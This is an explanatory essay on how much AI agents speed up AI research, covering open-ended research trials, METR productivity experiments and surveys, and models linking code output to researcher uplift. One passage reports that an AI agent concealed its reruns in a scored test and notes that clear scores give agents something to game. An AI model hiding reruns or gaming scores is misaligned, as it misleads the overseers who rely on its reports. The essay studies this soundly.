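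SDPO is also a demanding standard because it is a published success, and researchers don't publish most of the ideas that fail. A typical human researcher with 3,000 hours of chip time might not have found anything as good either. InnovationEval has so far used only this one paper, though Epoch AI plans to add more.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

InnovationEval still gave the agents a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave them only a research question. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' authors reviewed the agents' work.

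One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, chips for experiments, and $3,000 to spend on model use.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with the chips, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

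Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 out of 6 for the personality paper and 1 for the detector paper. The reviewers objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to what they had tried first themselves, but the agents went wrong when early experiments failed. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Within 14 hours, the detector agent had used artificial changes to the data to reject all six approaches it considered, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but called the general conclusion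 "a huge leap".

More money would probably not have helped, because both agents spent less than half of their model budget. More time might not have helped either. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent an extra day after it submitted a draft that its own reviewer rated below the standard for acceptance. The personality agent used the day for one more ambitious test, which failed, and the detector agent kept revising the same paper.

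The agents could also send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. For example, the personality agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words from a list of typical vocabulary. The AI reviewer had already questioned the word lists when David Africa, one of the original authors, called the measure potentially circular, because the training would raise the word count whether or not the model's personality had changed.

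But it raised the most serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims, and never started over with a better design. The papers became more honest but no more useful. Part of judging a result is recognizing which objections are fatal, and the agents did this poorly even after the objections had been raised.

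The AI reviewer's reliability is also uncertain. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A test of whether it can recognise good research would have to include good papers.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software in case the first software had limited the agents' performance. Sol improved on the earlier attempts by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but otherwise made many of the same mistakes. It also spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to develop the best one.

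Sol reported its negative result honestly here, although the same model had concealed its reruns in Epoch AI's test. One run of each kind is too few to establish why. A likely reason is that Epoch AI gave it a score to beat, which it could do by luck, while a negative result was an acceptable way to finish a paper. If so, labs face a trade-off, because clear scores help agents make progress but also give them something to game.

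Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at open-ended research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Several members of the core team have publicly argued that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon, and they acknowledge that this view could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted its results. The team released the reviews and much of the other material so that others can check them. The original authors had also worked on their questions for months, while the agents had six days. Even so, the flaws were basic, and the reviewers were confident in their verdicts.

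### How much research needs judgement?

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even without good judgement. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models, come years apart. In the years between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI agents now do this work well. People could keep setting the direction, which is a small share of the work, while each person steers far more projects. Anthropic also thinks AI systems may learn judgement, just as they learned to explain jokes after a period of being bad at it.

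The weak-to-strong experiment is good evidence for the first part of this argument, since the agents made rapid progress without any obvious skill at picking ideas in advance. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. In later tests by Prime Intellect, an AI company, none of the agents' runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled existing ones. A lab would gladly accept such improvements, whether or not they were original.

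The opposing view is that choosing problems and spotting false results are the scarce skills in research, and that running more experiments doesn't make them less scarce. The Epoch AI study supports this view. SDPO is the kind of incremental improvement that Anthropic's argument is about, not a once-in-a-decade idea like the Transformer, and the agents still fell far short of it. "See what breaks, fix it and try again" also takes a lot of judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a small gain is real, whether it will last at a larger scale and whether the idea or the code is to blame for a failure.

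There is limited evidence of improvement. Scores on the next-step test rose 13 percentage points in five months, but the test covers only a narrow kind of decision. Kirgis and colleagues got noticeably better papers from Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning than without it, but both versions had the same main weaknesses. Labs have since released stronger models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six, including the two in the title, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Those tasks test more than research judgement, so the results don't show whether the newest models have become better at choosing ideas.

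Much of the disagreement is about how much of a frontier lab's work can be scored easily and reliably. Agents already do well on work that can, such as making code run faster. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined measures. A lab can also turn some open-ended questions into scored ones by designing a good test. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck in safety research. But designing a test that agents can't game, and that predicts what will work in a real model, also takes research judgement.

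The number of people a lab needs also depends on how long they spend checking results. Suppose that setting the direction takes 5% of the work on a project and agents do everything else. One researcher could then steer as many projects as twenty did before. If checking the agents' results takes another 15%, that researcher could steer only as many as five did. Agents with better judgement would reduce the time people spend on both tasks, but honest write-ups from agents could alone save much of the checking time, even if people still chose every question.

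## How much working time does AI save?

An agent saves a lab time only if instructing it and checking its work take people less time than doing the work themselves. The saving is hard to measure because the same person can't do a task for the first time both with and without AI.

Researchers estimate how much working time AI saves in three ways. In a controlled experiment, they randomly choose which tasks people do with AI and compare how long tasks take with and without it. A survey asks people how much faster they think they work with AI. An output count compares how much people produce before and after they start using AI, usually measured in lines of code or finished changes.

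Output counts tend to overstate the time saved, because AI may write longer code that does the same job, and developers may split one change into several. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies of real software work that found increases of 14% to 51% in such counts, but some of the increase may not have been extra work. The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic may be inflated for the same reasons.

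Surveys rely on people estimating how long their work would have taken without AI, which gets harder the longer they have used it. Experiments avoid this guesswork but often use artificial tasks. In one by Peng and colleagues, which found a 56% speed-up, developers built a very basic web server that had to pass automatic tests they could see. Most software work is very different, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs.

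### METR's 2025 experiment

Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for an experiment on real work and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not inflate the results by using AI to write longer code or make smaller changes. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

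Becker and colleagues measured the effect as a change in time:

*change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1*

The developers expected their tasks to take 24% less time when they could use AI. Experts in machine learning expected a 38% reduction, and experts in economics expected 39%. The tasks actually took 19% longer. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

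The slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of today's agents, which are far more capable. The confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%, so even in early 2025 the true slowdown could have been very small. Becker and colleagues also found that many of its likely causes were specific to the setting. People who have worked on the same code for five years presumably gain less from an assistant than newcomers do. However, engineers at AI labs also work on large codebases they know well, so the study resembles their work more closely than most experiments do.

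The developers' mistaken belief is more relevant today, because better AI doesn't automatically make people better at judging how much time it saves. Someone who runs several agents while doing other work may find this even harder to judge.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the experiment's results. For comparison, the last column of the table converts each change in time into a coding speed-up, or how many times faster the work goes with AI.

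| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Coding speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

Both newer intervals include zero, so these results alone don't show that AI saved any time. METR (2026) still thinks that AI probably did save time and that the estimates are too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others were unwilling to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to say no.

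One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one task like this and nine smaller ones that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. If the developer submits only the nine smaller tasks, the measured saving will be 10%. All ten tasks would take 38 hours by hand and 18.2 hours with AI, a saving of more than half. The missing tasks and developers were the ones for which AI made the most difference, but METR thinks they were only a minority, so the true bias was probably smaller than in this example.

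Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they submitted if they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those. Recording the time also became difficult because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent takes an hour and its user spends 50 minutes on another task, it's unclear whether the first task took an hour or ten minutes.

METR therefore calls its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. That may not be quite the same as a lower bound on time saved on the work they used to do, because some of the missing tasks may be work that nobody would have done without AI, like Anthropic's 800 bug fixes.

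METR is considering several other study designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing which to submit, but the work would be less realistic. METR could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more of the keenest AI users would probably refuse to take part.

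### Speed and value

When AI speeds up some tasks much more than others, people change what they work on, so "how much does AI help?" no longer has a single answer. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and code changes. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

The engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between the two types of work. Before AI, this produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change. With AI, it produces four of each. METR assumes that the engineer needs both, and defines the value of a day's work as the square root of the product of documents and code changes. Doubling both doubles the value, but doubling only one raises it by about 41%.

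| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster does AI make the old day's work? | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67× |
| How much more valuable is the new day's work? | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24× |
| How much longer would the new day's work take without AI? | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3× |

All three answers are correct for the same engineer using the same AI. For a manager asking whether the old work needs fewer people, the relevant answer is 1.67, which means 40% fewer hours. Using 3 would overstate the reduction as two thirds.

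If people know where AI helps them and choose the tasks that produce the most value, the gain in value falls between the other two answers. The developers in METR's first experiment were badly wrong about where AI helped, so real figures may not follow this order.

A "Cadillac task" is METR's term for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week having AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The other 36 hours of work go no faster. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 76 hours, so the researcher can truthfully claim to be working 1.9 times as fast. But if nobody needed the dashboard, the week was worth 10% less than one without AI.

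AI can also let staff do valuable work that they didn't have time for before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an example from METR's interviews at Anthropic, where a researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each would have taken a day or more to code. If one of those experiments leads to a better model, it could be worth far more than the coding time AI saved.

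### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without it.

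METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The number of copies should be higher than the number of months, because extra people help less than extra speed. METR didn't clearly find this difference, which suggests that many respondents gave a general impression of how useful AI is rather than working out an answer to each question.

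Looking back, the respondents gave median estimates that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. March 2025 falls within the period of METR's first experiment, in which developers believed AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast when it had slowed them down. The survey respondents were different people doing a wider range of work, so they may have been right about themselves. But their estimate for March 2025 is so close to the developers' mistaken one that it isn't strong evidence of a real gain.

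METR looked closely at the seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. It found public results of the work for two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Two more gave descriptions that didn't fit what METR knows about agents' abilities. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though the work was probably more impressive in quantity than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

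METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR's best guess is that its staff knew about the earlier experiment and corrected their estimates for it. But they may have corrected too much, or AI may help less with the work they do.

About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to do so. The respondents do seem to value the tools highly. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, though METR considers this weak evidence because employers receive much of the benefit.

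### Anthropic's fourfold estimate

Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked respondents to consider only the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. If they did so, they left out most Cadillac tasks, so the poll comes closer to measuring time saved on old work than a general question about speed would. They could still have included extra work within those projects, such as more plots or more thorough tests.

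Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than respondents reported. It suspects that many of them didn't think carefully about the exact question or their own biases, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

The developers in METR's first experiment thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated theirs by the same factor, their real gain was a factor of about 2.7. There is no strong reason to expect the same error from different people using a much better model, but the calculation gives some idea of how large the correction might be.

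The poll was at least larger than Anthropic's surveys for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which each had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk, criticising the sample size, the framing and the wording of the questions. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the result if most respondents are wrong in the same direction.

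### Would a fourfold gain have been obvious?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as productive in the sense of a serial acceleration, that is, as useful as everyone working four times as fast. Such a large gain, Greenblatt argued, would have made AI progress much faster than Anthropic itself believed it to be. The argument uses a simple formula for the pace of research, in which each input is a multiple of its normal level:

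*pace of research = (serial acceleration)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45*

If people work four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to bigger training runs, which wouldn't speed up, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic considers a doubling of the pace of progress a dramatic acceleration. It had estimated that AI would need to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it did then to double the pace. By Greenblatt's formula, it would be enough for staff to work about five times as fast.

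Greenblatt's own guess was a serial acceleration of about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone, with low confidence in both. Under the formula, a 1.55 times acceleration makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, which would be easy to miss because progress in the field is uneven.

The exponents are the weakest part of the argument. Greenblatt also finds it somewhat plausible that the exponent for labour is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. With 0.3, a fourfold acceleration would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, so Anthropic's poll could be right without any dramatic effect on progress. With 0.7, progress would be slightly more than twice as fast.

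Greenblatt's estimate may also have been too low, or at least soon out of date. METR (2026) calculated in July that if the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic involved no loss of quality, each researcher's output had probably more than doubled. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the speedup. By that estimate, AI alone would have made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formula, that requires a serial acceleration of slightly more than four.

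This doesn't show that the March poll was right. METR's estimate is for October, after models had improved for seven more months, and it covers progress on well-specified tasks. METR also wouldn't have been surprised if the true pace had been closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. With the same 80% share for AI, those rates would imply serial accelerations of about 1.75 and 9, so the evidence fits almost any view of how productive Anthropic's staff have become.

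Staff's own estimates of the speedup have kept rising. In informal Slack emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work. According to Brinsa, METR treated this as very loose evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, a true 12-fold serial acceleration would make overall progress almost three times as fast, which is at the upper end of what METR thought possible.

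### What each figure measures

Although all of these figures describe how much AI helps people, only METR's experiments measure how much time it saves on fixed tasks.

| Figure | How obtained | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| +19% time (METR, early 2025) | Experiment | Time on fixed tasks |
| −18% and −4% time (METR, from August 2025) | Experiment | Time on fixed tasks, without many of those where AI helps most |
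| 4× (Anthropic, March 2026) | Self-report | Extra output on projects staff would have worked on anyway |
| 8× code (Anthropic, second quarter of 2026) | Count | Extra output, including code nobody would otherwise have written |
| 3× speed (METR, early 2026) | Self-report | Neither: time saved on a changed mix of tasks |
| 1.4–2× value (METR, early 2026) | Self-report | Neither: how much more the work is worth |
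| 1.55× (Greenblatt, spring 2026) | Informed guess | Neither: how much faster staff would have to work to make up for losing AI |

METR's experiments involved open-source developers rather than lab staff, and ended before today's strongest agents existed. Among the figures from inside a lab, Anthropic's poll comes closest to measuring how many hours AI saves on work people did before they had AI, but it relies entirely on respondents' own judgement.

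METR recommends improving surveys by asking about value instead of speed, and by giving managers or productivity researchers priority over individual staff. Greenblatt would most like to hear from employees who understand exactly what each kind of gain means, even if they aren't a representative sample. METR has also suggested asking people what they would accept in exchange for giving up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. A lab that did this could compare their work with that of colleagues who kept it. But if AI makes its researchers four times as productive, the lab would lose three quarters of a month's output for each person in the group without AI.

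## How much more research does one person do when coding gets faster?

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and each experiment takes five hours of coding and five hours of other work, such as planning, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. The researcher finishes four experiments a week. If an agent makes the coding instant, each experiment still takes five hours, so the researcher can finish eight a week. Further improvements in coding can't raise that number.

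This is Amdahl's law applied to one person. If coding takes up a share α of someone's time and becomes s times as fast, the same mix of work goes faster by a factor of:

*1 ÷ ((1 − α) + α ÷ s)*

If coding takes half of the working time (α = 0.5), doubling its speed makes the whole job 1.33 times as fast. Coding eight times as fast makes the job 1.78 times as fast, and if coding took no time, the job would be twice as fast.

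Faster coding can also add to the half of the job that isn't coding. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a software team whose AI assistant drafts code quickly, but whose reviewers miss some of the errors, which the team has to fix later. The average task gets faster, but a few take much longer. If checking the agent's code adds an hour to each experiment, the researcher in the example finishes fewer than seven experiments a week, even if coding takes no time. Similarly, Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas for projects and tools than the company can pursue.

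### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law gives the right limit only if every experiment needs as much code as before. When code takes less time to write, researchers may use more of it, for example by testing twenty versions of an idea instead of three. The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic suggests that the mix of work there has changed. If coding used to take half of engineers' time and the mix had stayed the same, their code output could have doubled at most.

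Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a model in July 2026 to work out what the eightfold rise implies about research. It divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and combines them with a standard formula from economics:

*research output = (α·code^ρ + (1 − α)·other^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

Here "code" and "other" are the amounts of each kind of work, as multiples of what the researcher did before AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one can replace the other. If σ is close to 0, extra code is nearly useless without extra planning and analysis. If σ is high, code can stand in for other work, as when a researcher runs a hundred variants instead of carefully choosing three.

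Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, both before and after AI. When coding becomes s times as fast, its share of their time therefore becomes:

*new share = α·s^(σ−1) ÷ (α·s^(σ−1) + 1 − α)*

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work, is above 1, a researcher spends a larger share of their time coding when coding gets faster. If σ is below 1, the researcher soon has enough code and moves time to other work. If σ is exactly 1, the split of time doesn't change.

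Researcher uplift, U, is the factor by which total research output rises, or Greenblatt's serial acceleration applied to one person. Putting the new shares of time into the formula for research output gives:

*U = (α·s^(σ−1) + 1 − α)^(1/(σ−1))*

The rise in code output, M, is the coding speed-up multiplied by the change in coding's share of time. If coding goes ten times as fast but gets half as much time, M is 5. In symbols, this simplifies to:

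*M = s^σ·U^(1−σ)*

When σ = 0, the formula for U becomes Amdahl's law. When σ = 1, the exponent involves division by zero, but as σ approaches 1, the formula approaches a simpler rule, U = M^α. METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and code changes follows this rule with α = 0.5, which is why five times as many code changes made the day's work only 2.24 times as valuable.

### From eight times the code to research output

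Anthropic has published M, but nobody outside the company knows how much faster coding has become there. Kwa sets M = 8 and α = 0.5, then solves for s and U at different values of σ.

| σ | Coding speed-up (s) | Coding's share of time after AI | Amount of other work | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 1.66× | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 1× | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 0.34× | 2.91× |

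With σ = 0.5, researchers move about two thirds of their coding time to other work, so they must code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. With σ = 2, they spend most of the week coding, so coding less than five times as fast is enough.

These are very different ways to work, yet U hardly changes. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that two effects cancel out. A low σ implies a huge coding speed-up instead of a modest one, but it also makes extra code worth less without more of the other work.

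The cancellation is close only because M happens to be near 8. For σ near 1, Kwa shows that changing σ alters the logarithm of U by approximately:

*α(1 − α) × ((ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M) × (σ − 1)*

The middle term is zero when M is about 7.4 and only 0.08 when M is 8. If code output rose to 20 times its old level, the same three values of σ would give uplifts of 3.4, 4.5 and 6.0, so the model will become less informative if code output keeps growing. Kwa estimates that code output may already have passed ten times its old level by the end of June.

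Kwa argues that code output is still a better starting point than the coding speed-up because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time. If coding became eight times as fast, U could be 2.2, 2.8 or 4.5, depending on which of the three values of σ was right. Estimates of the speed-up may also be too high. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from coding agents and treated the time saved on tasks people gave them as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

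Kwa also concludes from the eightfold rise that σ is probably at least 0.5. With σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5% of researchers' time, which Kwa considers implausible. This estimate depends on what counts as coding time. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months, but presumably spent many hours telling agents what to write. The model only makes sense if those hours count as coding.

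### How much of the job was coding?

U depends much more on α than on σ. Kwa chose α = 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and is quite unsure about it. With α = 0.3 and the same eightfold rise in code, U is 1.78 for σ = 0.5, 1.87 for σ = 1 and 1.86 for σ = 2. All three are again nearly the same, but about a third lower than with α = 0.5. With α = 0.7 and σ = 1, U is 4.3.

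The reason is easiest to see when σ = 1, because the time spent on each kind of work then stays the same and only the coding part of the job produces more. An eightfold increase in coding output raises total output much less if coding used to take 30% of the time than if it took 70%.

In this case, U is at least 2 only if α is at least one third. Kwa concludes that an uplift below 2 would require serious problems with the code count, but it could also mean that coding was a smaller part of the job.

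Half seems a reasonable guess for the share of time that people who build and run experiments spend coding, and it fits what Owen's interviewees said about their work. But the people who merge code at Anthropic also include engineers who may have coded for most of the day, so an average across all of them could be too high or too low for researchers.

### What the extra code is worth

The model counts every new line of code as equivalent to an old one, which would be wrong if AI code is wordier. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added more lines when they could use it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57 times as many). Kwa uses 1.83 as a central figure but calls it sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a real increase in code of about 4.4 times, which cuts U from 2.8 to about 2.1.

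Kwa doubts that wordy AI code inflates measured code output by much more than a factor of two. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Wordiness probably explains little of the later growth, because AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period and newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones. Kwa's evidence about the newer models is anecdotal, though. Kwa also notes that researchers may stop reading code when agents produce it very quickly, in which case nobody would notice it getting longer.

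The quality of the code matters as well as its length. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) compares code changes written by AI with those written by people. The AI changes drew 1.92 times as many review objections that had to be resolved before merging, but developers later had to undo the AI changes less often than the human ones. Anthropic counts only merged code, so the extra objections don't make the merged lines worse, but resolving them takes time from other work.

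Cadillac tasks also add to the code count. At METR, people have had AI diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The model partly accounts for this, because each extra piece of code adds less than the one before when other work doesn't keep up. But there may be more of this code than the model predicts. If half of the new total were worth only a tenth as much as ordinary code, the eightfold rise would be worth about as much as a 4.4-fold rise in ordinary code, and U would also fall to about 2.1.

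Kwa suggests a lower limit on the value of such code. Suppose AI lets someone build in one hour a tool that would take 25 hours by hand. If that person has sensible priorities, the tool must be worth at least an hour of ordinary work, or 4% of the value of 25 hours of hand-written code. Most people at METR get a smaller speed-up, so by this reasoning their marginal code is worth at least 4% as much as code they would have written by hand.

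### People who enjoy coding with AI

That reasoning, like the rest of the model, assumes that people use their time well. Under that assumption, if researchers write eight times as much code, the code must have been worth writing. Kwa accepts that the assumption is dubious, because people also choose work that is convenient or fun, and coding with agents is often more fun than coding used to be.

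A mistake here could matter more than wordy code. Imagine that coding becomes five times as fast and researchers enjoy it so much that they spend 80% of their time on it instead of 50%. They produce eight times as much code and 0.4 times as much of everything else. If σ is 1, their research output rises by a factor of about 1.8. If σ is 0.5, it falls by about a quarter, because they do too little analysis to make use of the code. The model would give an uplift of about 2.8 in both cases, because the code count is the same. This example is extreme, and managers would probably notice that research had slowed.

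Measuring coding speed directly is a rough check on the code count. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked for a randomised trial of how much a more capable AI adds to productivity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports such a pilot. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

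Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.6 by late 2025, when their code output was 2.5 times the old level. If σ is 1, the later rise to 8 times the old level would require coding to become 3.2 times as fast. The pilot's speedup was only 1.8 times, so some of the growth might have come from wordier code, less useful code or more hours spent coding. But this is weak evidence, because the pilot used one task with a clear score, and Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview rather than Fable 5 during at least part of that period.

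### Uneven gains

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway script more than changing the code that runs a large experiment. Kwa tests this with a version of the model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes that neither can easily substitute for the other. In this version, the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code.

If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code, the eightfold rise implies that low-stakes coding became about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding about 2.8 times as fast. They would produce about 12 times as much low-stakes code but only 4 times as much high-stakes code. U would be 2.49, compared with 2.83 when all coding speeds up equally. If low-stakes code started at 30% to 90% of coding time, the range Kwa considers plausible, U would be between 2.33 and 2.66.

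Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did. The formula for the value of the code weights the two kinds of code differently from the formula for the time spent on them. Using consistent weights gives a range of about 2.4 to 2.8, so the conclusion is much the same.

Kwa also considers a more extreme case, in which AI enormously speeds up a small amount of low-stakes coding and barely helps with anything else. This seems unlikely now that people write so little code by hand. Kwa cites the gains reported in METR's survey as further evidence against this case, although self-reports are weak support.

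Gains can also differ between people. The model treats 8 as an average across everyone who merged code during the previous twelve months. That average would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, even if nobody became more productive, and fall if sales staff began to submit small changes. Kwa doubts that the group has changed enough to matter much.

Which of these people do research may matter more. Suppose researchers produce five times as much code as before, and an equal number of product engineers, starting from the same level, produce eleven times as much. With α = 0.5 and σ = 1, the average increase of eight times would imply an uplift of 2.8, but the researchers' uplift is only 2.2. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish staff numbers separately for researchers and engineers, and by seniority. Publishing code output with the same breakdown would help separate the researchers'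 increase from the engineers'.

### Help with work other than coding

In every estimate, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding. That is clearly too pessimistic, since agents at OpenAI also monitor training runs and answer technical questions. If AI makes the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the gain in the central case rises from 2.83-fold to 3.22-fold. That half would have to go twice as fast to reach the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in March.

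But agents can also slow down the other half of the job by giving people more code to review and more results to interpret. If this made that work 20% less productive, U would fall from 2.83 to about 2.5. The overall effect could be positive or negative, and it probably differs between someone who mostly runs experiments and someone who mostly reviews other people's code.

### One metric or several

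Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone have given Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5. Kwa considers an uplift below 2 unlikely, because wordiness, useless code or badly used time would have to reduce the gains greatly, and the agents would have to help little outside coding. The estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, because that pace also depends on computing power.

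Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on the developer experiments, agrees that an individual researcher could plausibly have an uplift of 2, but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from the code count. Rush says that at this early stage "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". Rush also gives more weight to possible problems with the count. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8. With α = 0.5 and σ = 1, that gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 in the spring.

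Rush's figures are also guesses, but they show that moderate amounts of wordiness and useless code can together bring U below 2. A smaller α would lower U further, and AI help with work other than coding would raise it. An uplift of about 1.5 to 3 therefore seems consistent with the eightfold rise in code. Anthropic could narrow this range by surveying how its researchers divide their time, and by measuring how many lines its engineers could delete from samples of old and new code without changing what the code does.

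## Can automated labour speed up a lab whose computing power is limited?

In Kwa's model, an eightfold rise in merged code makes a researcher about 2.83 times as productive. That researcher can prepare and interpret nearly three times as many experiments, but the lab can run them all only if it has enough chips. If the lab already uses all its research compute, it will have to shrink, delay or drop some of the extra experiments.

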